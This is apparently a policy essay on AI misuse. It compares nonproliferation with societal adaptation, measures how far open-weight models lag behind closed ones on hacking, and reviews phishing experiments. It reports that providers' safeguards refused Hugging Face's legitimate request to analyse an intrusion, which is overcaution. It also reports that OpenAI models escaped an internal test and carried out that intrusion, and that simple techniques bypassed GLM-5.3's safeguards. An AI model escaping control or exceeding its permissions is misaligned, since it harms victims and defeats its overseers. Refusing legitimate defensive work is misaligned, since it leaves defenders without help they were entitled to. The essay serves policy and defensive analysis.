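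A policy that depends on one chokepoint is also brittle. A single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Governments would probably respond to each leak by tightening control. Kapoor and Narayanan expect real enforcement to require licences for models, limits on open weights and even limits on access to closed models. They ask advocates of such control where they would stop, and whether they would require government approval for every release or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of control that already exists.

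Some advocates draw a clear line, as Hendrycks and colleagues do at the skills of an expert virologist. Escalation is still a problem, because if the cost of reaching that skill level keeps falling, the government has to watch more and more people to enforce the same rule.

The erosion argument itself assumes that somebody will keep publishing capable weights. Chinese companies have done so since early 2025. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) notes that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for encouraging open source while ensuring "security and controllability", and that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If it restrained China's developers, restrictions elsewhere would stay effective for longer.

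### Encryption and bug-finding tools

The US government once tried to keep strong encryption from criminals. It controlled exports of encryption software, proposed that products include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a warning about the harm restrictions can do. The comparison has limits, because encryption mostly protects its users, whereas a model could help someone design a pathogen that kills people who never used the model. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a contrasting case, in which terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

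Their other precedent, fuzzing software, is closer to AI. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use these tools too, but the tools became mainly defensive because defenders had better access to the systems under test and the security industry paid for much of the work.

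Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and accept that restricting access could help in the short run.

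### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains more fully why restrictions weaken. She accepts most of the case for guarded access: AI may soon make massively harmful attacks easier, some people will attempt them, and society is not ready. She rejects only the conclusion that long-term nonproliferation is the answer.

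Her reason is that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching last year's best falls quickly as chips and training methods improve. A policy has a frontier target if it concerns whoever is building the most capable systems at the time. It has a fixed-capability target if it concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist only needs a model that is good enough, even if a better one exists.

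*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, though it sold training services and so had a reason to advertise a low price. If costs did keep falling tenfold every two years, a dangerous capability that cost $1 billion to create would cost $1 million six years later. A regulator that might have needed to watch five companies at first might then need to watch thousands of firms, universities and individuals.

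Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had worked this way, with the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The distinction also explains why the same tool can work for one purpose and fail at another. Chip controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train a frontier model. Toner therefore thinks that some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose are more promising for agreements between the United States and China than for stopping terrorists.

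### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner criticises opponents of nonproliferation for stopping at the argument that it would fail, since the danger remains. Her alternative starts from the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

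Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by slightly delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping frontier models private at first. Researchers can add to that time by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, using tests of how much a model helps people do parts of the work needed to make a biological weapon. Suppose an ability appears in January and an equivalent open-weight model would normally follow in December, 11 months later. A forecast the previous July adds six months of warning, and a three-month delay in the open release brings the total to 20 months. This time is worth little unless somebody uses it to repair software, prepare hospitals or improve disease monitoring.

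This is a middle position, and it is closer to the other side than the titles suggest. Toner finds that many people who speak of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that voluntary evaluations before release could help by giving defenders time. The main dispute is with anyone who wants to withhold a fixed capability indefinitely.

Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even threats that arrive one at a time could be too much if the buffer is very short or if operators of power and water systems cannot change their practices in time. There would be no buffer at all if a new technique suddenly made models that people have already downloaded much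 better at hacking. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Refusals, guarded access and limits on publishing weights act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, which makes dangerous use harder or more costly; defence, which stops the use from causing the initial harm; and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards.

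Their examples include a terrorist group that uses AI to attack infrastructure such as a power grid. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and get better at detecting intruders early. If the group attacks anyway, the operator can defend the grid if it has already used AI to find and repair flaws, and can share warnings with other operators. If the power fails, hospitals need backup power, engineers need to have practised restarting the grid, and compensation can spread the cost.

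Several partial measures can be safer than one good one. Suppose attacks on a power grid would cause $100 million of expected damage a year. Avoidance prevents 20% of the attacks, defence stops half of the rest, and remedies such as backup generators halve the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage falls to $20 million. A restriction on AI that prevented 80% of the attacks would do equally well. But if the restriction failed completely, the damage would return to $100 million, while a failure of the defence alone would raise it to $40 million. The backup generators would also work if the attackers used no AI, or if a storm brought down the lines.

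The layers are not fully independent, though. A poor utility that cannot repair its software may also have old generators and no time for drills, so its defences would tend to fail together. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, not replace them, but they also list obstacles to it. The people in charge may not know about the threat, their institutions may lack money or skill, and some measures need other countries to cooperate. Society took decades to act on smoking even after people widely understood its dangers.

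Kapoor and Narayanan similarly admit that governments have an underwhelming record on resilience, the approach they propose. Even transparency and auditing rules, which both sides of the debate support, had produced no concrete federal action in the United States when they wrote. They blame the number of people who have to act, since resilience needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of local organisations. But a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, which makes restriction tempting even to people who doubt that it will work.

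An American executive order later addressed a small part of this problem. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it directs the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates scans for software flaws and decides which repairs come first. Hospitals and utilities still have to carry out the repairs. The same article reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

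### When does access help defenders more?

Three days after the open letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to build open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". The alliance does not oppose closed models and wants openness paired with safeguards, testing and rapid repair. Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

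The alliance's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, which runs the largest public library of AI models. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 the company's staff first sent the record of the intrusion to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords in house.

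Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from an internal test and carried out the intrusion. The attack came from a company with closed models and the defence used an open-weight model, which supports the letter's point that closed models can fail badly. But the intrusion was an accident in a test, not misuse by a customer, so it is weak evidence about who gains when criminals and defenders can download the same model. Hugging Face also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

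A provider could also solve the problem by verifying defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* proposes giving trusted defenders quick access to its best computer security models while keeping monitoring in place. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* replies that such access reaches only a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up a list can predict who will be attacked next. Defenders can use open-weight models without being on a list, but both they and attackers can do so without being monitored.

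Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI depends first on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and install it on every exposed machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that AI is shrinking the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks. Suppose AI lets both sides find a flaw on the same day, and attackers need three days to exploit it. A browser maker that updates most of its users within two days is nearly safe. A hospital that takes 60 days, because it must wait for a supplier and then for a quiet weekend, is exposed for 57. If AI triples the number of flaws found, the hospital has three times as many of these periods of exposure, while the browser maker still has almost none.

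Money and skill matter too. Hugging Face had its own machines and specialists who could switch models during an emergency. A school can download the same model for free but may have nobody to run it. Attackers may find it easier to buy help. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects an underground market to host open-weight models for criminals, as existing markets already sell malicious software and stolen logins. He also objects to the restriction on Mythos, which runs on private servers under constant monitoring, because he says it kept the best tool from defenders while attackers got one almost as good.

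Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is a working way to use it. Defenders benefit directly from finding flaws because they can then fix them. They benefit less from exploits, which mostly help them prove that a flaw is serious. Fuzzers mainly find flaws, so their history is less reassuring about models that can also build exploits.

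In biology, the claim that openness itself brings safety is weak, because giving every laboratory a capable model would not make vaccine factories run faster, and one malicious user might do enormous harm. The other argument for wide access, resilience, is stronger. An attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan propose intervening at those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening is also a form of guarded access, applied to materials instead of AI, and it lets suppliers refuse a suspicious customer whichever model the customer used.

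## How long leading capabilities stay scarce, and what defenders do with the time

Keeping a capability with a few guarded providers protects people only until attackers can get something about as good elsewhere. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to happen quickly. Anyone who wants to withhold a capability permanently has to believe that governments can delay attackers' access indefinitely. Researchers have measured the capability lag, the time by which open-weight models trail the best closed models, for both general ability and hacking. Most of their estimates for 2026 are between three and ten months.

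### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation between money and performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is a developer's spending on compute, f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that those operations yield. Both functions improve over time. Operations per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates would cut the cost by a little over 70% a year. Actual prices fit this well: reaching that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

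This fall in cost has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders keep advancing and tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Suppose the cost of any given level of performance falls by three quarters each year. A leading company spends $1.6 billion on a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. Matching that model costs $400 million after one year and $100 million after two, when a startup with that budget can do it. A university group with $1.6 million has to wait about five years. But if the leading company spends another $1.6 billion after two years, it gets a model that would have cost $25.6 billion at the start, so the startup is still two years behind.

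Under these assumptions, the lag follows from two ratios:

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(old cost ÷ cost a year later)

The startup's lag is log 16 ÷ log 4, or two years. If costs fell tenfold each year, the lag would be about 14 months. If costs fell fourfold each year but the leader doubled its spending annually while the startup's stayed flat, the leader would outspend the startup 64 to 1 in year two, and the startup would need three years to match that year's model.

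Pilz and colleagues start from a simple case in which budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods private, so others take longer to catch up. They catch up sooner when performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives much of a lead.

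Criminals usually gain a capability when the first follower willing to publish it catches up, even if they couldn't afford to develop it themselves. If the startup publishes its weights in year two, the university group and every fraudster get the capability then too, without paying to train anything. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before a capability spreads a "critical period", which is much the same as Toner's adaptation buffer. They add that some dangerous systems may never go through one. A specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host might help a weapon maker without ever needing much compute.

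### Measured lags

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that did as well on the same tests, and count the time between them. They differ mainly in the tests they use. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one general score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's separate index for computer security skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the British institute's own hacking tests. Lyptus Research, whose results appear in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, rated hacking tasks by how long they take people.

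An analysis on an online forum measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models on 17 benchmarks, separating benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. For each score, such as 45% or 50%, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed that score to when an open-weight model did.

| Measured by | Tests | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
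| Epoch AI | General index | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 3 months for the best model |
| Forum analysis | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Forum analysis | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
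| Barry | Index of computer security skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to a few requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In the second, models had to carry out a whole attack across a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

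GLM-5.2 therefore seems better at single steps than at keeping a long operation going. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or for lack of planning. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so a model might do much worse against a well-guarded company.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 80 such tasks with the closed model or about 3,500 with the open one. So a model that is months behind can still increase harm by making many more attempts affordable.

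In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held". But closed models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking that spring, so a similar lag now gives everyone access to much more dangerous skills.

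### Why the numbers differ

Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of open-weight models. Their developers can train on the published questions or similar ones, which can raise scores more than general ability. That would explain why the lag on private benchmarks is almost twice as long. But private benchmarks can also understate the ability of Chinese models, because testers often run them on outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

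The lag depends even more on which skill is tested. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights came out. But Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American government assessment of its hacking, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, led CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, with 84.5% to 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to jyn's *a year to fix security*. However, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had no published CyberGym score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, Astra scored 100% and GLM-5.3 was well behind.

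The measured lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open-weight model had appeared. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's figure of 6–7 months for computer security counts back from October, although Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights in August. Counting back from the release would give a lag of about five months, in the middle of AISI's range.

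All these measurements count from the date a company announces or releases a closed model. If a company finishes a model in January, releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the measured lag is five months, but the company has had the capability for eight. The true lag is therefore longer than the one in the table, though the extra months help defenders only if the company warns them or lets them use the model. The measurements are also only a rough guide to future lags, because open-weight developers may match the models of December faster or slower than they matched those of early 2026.

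### What shortens or lengthens the lag

The lag is shorter than the gap in training compute alone would suggest. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If the compute needed for a given score falls to a quarter each year, a model trained with an eleventh of the compute should reach the same score about 21 months later. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well. Either methods are improving much faster than that, or the followers benefit from the leaders' work.

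Distillation lets a developer benefit from a stronger model by training on its answers, which is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation.

People disagree about how capable distilled models are. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that they appear comparable to the original models only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, citing the computer security skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Some of these skills come from the followers' own work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise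 security tasks in controlled environments. A crackdown on distillation would not stop such training. But distilling a model requires access to its answers, so releasing a model only to vetted users should delay imitators more than selling it to everyone.

The United States also has far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at 72%, against about 10% for China. In June 2026, Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data for a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). A month later, Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier. Chips may still explain why Chinese developers follow instead of lead, but to follow, they need only enough chips to match slightly older American models.

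Publishers of open weights can lengthen the lag themselves, but so far they have not lengthened it much. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, though it might have done even better with the data.

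Safeguards did little to make up for the short delays. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published the analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

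A model that anyone can download may still need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, attackers have to rent hardware or pay a hosting service for the first few months after a capability becomes public, before they can run it at home. A host could watch for abuse during those months.

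### Do defenders use the time?

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, began on April 7, 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that about 50 partners used the model in the first weeks and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Wider access came in stages. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, organisations could register with Anthropic and OpenAI to use their best models for this kind of work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

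Z.ai objected to limiting access in this way. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, not just a few chosen partners.

Mozilla's work on Firefox is the best example of a partner using its head start. Firefox 150 alone fixed 271 flaws found during the first evaluation of Mythos Preview, according to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results to stronger models and to its staff's improved methods of directing them and filtering out false alarms.

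*AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that repairs fell behind discoveries. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a software maker customarily gets up to 90 days to produce a fix before the finder makes the flaw public. That custom assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, an assumption that is less safe when many people have capable models.

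Installing patches also takes time. Most attacks exploit known flaws that organisations have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Digital Today reports that attackers exploited one flaw within about 10 hours of its disclosure and another within about 20.

Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the time between when Firefox's developers publish a fix in its open code and when users receive it. Using only the information available on each release date, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Hosts might have watched for abuse in these first months, but no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's,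 stopped the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a separate, previously unknown flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. Still, Mozilla had been one of the most diligent users of early access, and six months later an open-weight model could break into each new version of Firefox at a price many criminals could pay. Anthropic had shown that its guarded Mythos model had a similar ability in June.

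The researchers' advice is more about the release process than about AI. They recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out and shortening the wait before users get them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly update and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from it, users are exposed for about five days before the next update.

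In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical flaws in October 2026 that overstretched the specialists who respond to attacks. He takes the extra effort as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off.

### How much lag each policy needs

Guarding closed models keeps a hacking capability scarce only until other developers catch up, and the measured lags are months. To withhold the capability permanently, governments would also have to stop every developer able to catch up from publishing its models, in China as well as the United States, and the access effect would increase the number of such developers each year. In biology, where one successful attack could kill millions, even an extra year of scarcity might justify a burdensome restriction. But AISI warns against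 applying its hacking results to other capabilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than in hacking.

Staged access can work with a lag of months, provided that

lag after public release + private head start > time to find flaws + time to repair them + time to install the repairs

A browser maker might need a month to find flaws, a month to repair them and a week to update its users. It would be safe with a four-month lag and no head start. A manufacturer of hospital scanners might need one month to find flaws and three to repair them, and hospitals might take four more to install the update. That adds up to eight months, so a five-month lag and a two-month head start would leave the hospitals exposed for a month. To avoid this, they would need earlier access, a faster supplier, or a way to protect the scanners without an update, such as taking them off the network.

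Wide access from the first day does not depend on a delay before attackers get the capability, but it lets them start at the same time as everyone else. It suits organisations that can repair software within days and have the staff to run the models. With wide access, the scanners would be exposed for eight months instead of one.

The value of chip controls and action against distillation depends largely on what defenders do with the months these measures add. Two extra months would close the gap for the hospitals with a month to spare, but they would not make a water company safer if it never stops its pumps to install updates.

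## Phishing: what cheap, widely available systems add

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or a colleague and tries to get the recipient to open a link, give away a password or send money.

Spear phishing, which tailors each message to its target, used to take too much work for mass use. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) researched four people by hand and wrote an email to each, which took about 34 minutes per person. At that rate, 100,000 messages would take one person 28 working years. Attackers therefore saved tailored messages for valuable targets, such as finance directors, and sent everyone else the same generic text.

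AI removes most of that labour. Whether guarded access can help depends on whether attackers need a closed model or can do the job well enough with a small one on their own machine.

### A field test in Braunschweig

The largest test so far used small models. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) describes sending harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular security training. The researchers found public web pages linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees, so only those people could receive a tailored message.

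| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI, fully automated | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

One generic message was a fake password notice, and the other was an invitation to a staff survey. The automated messages were mostly about academic life, such as invitations to conferences. A senior researcher who knew phishing well wrote the hand-tailored messages, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.

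The 10.0% click rate is per message sent, while the other rates are per message delivered. The automated messages' rate per delivery was 10.4%, so the difference is small. The choice of comparison group matters more. Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but most people who got a generic message had no public web pages, and those people clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public pages, and 32 of them (5.3%) clicked. Compared with that group, automated tailoring nearly doubled the click rate. Because that group produced only 32 clicks, the true ratio could be a good deal higher or lower.

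All the models that produced the tailored messages ran locally, on a single data-centre graphics card. A 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 picked out the relevant text from web pages, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote a profile of each person, and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 wrote the email. The team avoided online services partly for privacy and partly because a real attacker would want secrecy. Because the models ran locally, no AI provider could have refused the requests, noticed the campaign while it was running or closed an account.

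The small models' first emails were often badly structured, so in preparation the team had a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, write sample phishing emails to fictitious people and trained Phi-4 on them, a very small-scale form of distillation. OpenAI could in principle have stopped that step, but an attacker needs to do it only once and could probably get the samples from a larger open-weight model instead.

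The system generated 4,010 emails for about $120, with $20 spent on web searches and $100 on about 50 hours of computing. Each email cost $0.03 and took 45 seconds, compared with seven minutes by hand.

More information about a person did not make the messages more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, and everyone else about 12%. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer concrete details when they had a lot of material. People who appear often online may also be warier. Better models could fix the lack of detail, and in a small trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models did. The researchers treat the 24.2% rate for hand-tailored messages as an upper bound for more advanced models, but those models might do better than a person with seven minutes per target.

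### Why Heiding and colleagues got 54%

Heiding and colleagues tested 101 people and found much higher click rates. Of those who received adapted spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. They used closed models, GPT-4o to research the targets and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails.

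The closed models don't explain the whole difference, because the participants were also very different. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers with flyers and emails around universities and offered a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their field of work and expected "targeted marketing emails". The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered, and they had received security training and a warning that fake phishing was coming. Even the spam got three times as many clicks from the volunteers as generic messages got in Braunschweig.

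The groups were also small. The 54% rate for automated emails comes from 14 of 26 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

The human competitors also differed. In Braunschweig, a person wrote to each target individually and easily beat the AI. The experts in the smaller study wrote one email about a research project that would suit people in many fields. A formatting error made the link look unusual in 11 of the 24 copies, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. In matching the experts, the AI therefore matched a good mass email that the formatting error had helped somewhat. Neither study sent messages from a closed model and a local model to comparable groups, so neither shows how much guarded access could achieve.

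### From clicks to losses

After a victim clicks, the criminal still needs them to type in a password, open a harmful file or approve a payment, and a login system or a bank may block the attempt. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a successful attack, so they borrowed rates from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. They used an industry figure of $136 for the criminal's gain per success. These numbers could be far off, but they allow a rough calculation.

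At the Braunschweig rates, 100,000 tailored messages would cost about $3,000 and bring about 10,000 clicks, while the same number of generic AI messages would bring 3,700. At the median marketing rate, the tailored campaign would take about $32,000 from its victims and the generic one about $12,000. The tailored campaign would take $8,000 at the lowest rate and $107,000 at the highest. The attacker also has to build the software, which Heiding and colleagues value at $16,120 of skilled work, so at the lowest rate the first campaign would lose money. About half the staff at Braunschweig had public pages, so if other workplaces are similar, sending 100,000 tailored messages would require a list of about 193,000 people.

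In the harm formula, a guarded provider mainly changes the share of attempts blocked, and only among attackers who use its model. The next table shows how many clicks result from 100,000 attempted messages as the share of attackers using local models varies. It assumes that guarded and local models write equally well, that every attacker sends the same number of messages, and that blocked attackers give up.

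| Attackers using local models | Provider blocks 50% | Provider blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 clicks | 1,000 clicks |
| 25% | 6,250 | 3,250 |
| 50% | 7,500 | 5,500 |
| 90% | 9,500 | 9,100 |

Raising the blocked share from 50% to 90% prevents 4,000 clicks if nobody uses a local model, but only 400 if nine in ten attackers use one.

Assuming that blocked attackers give up overstates the benefit of guarded access. If they all switch to an equally good local model, the number of clicks returns to 10,000 whatever the provider does. But assuming equal quality may understate the benefit. Suppose the closed model writes as well as the researcher in Braunschweig, so that 24.2% of recipients click, while local models stay at 10%. Without blocking, attackers would all choose the closed model and get 24,200 clicks in total. If the provider blocks 90% of the messages and the blocked attackers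 switch to local models, the total falls by more than half, to about 11,400, even though nobody has stopped attacking.

The guarded model's advantage at phishing will probably shrink. Phishing is what Toner calls a fixed-capability target, because an email only has to be convincing enough to fool its recipient. The small models in the Braunschweig test were already more than a year old when the paper appeared.

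### What criminals use

Nobody knows which row of the table is most accurate. The best evidence comes from AI companies, which mostly see misuse of their own products.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was developing tools such as malware, which 69% of the accounts did. Phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. Criminals may have moved their phishing to other models, lost interest in using AI for it, or got better at hiding it, and it is impossible to tell which from records of banned accounts. The team also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably misses many people who only asked for a few plausible emails.

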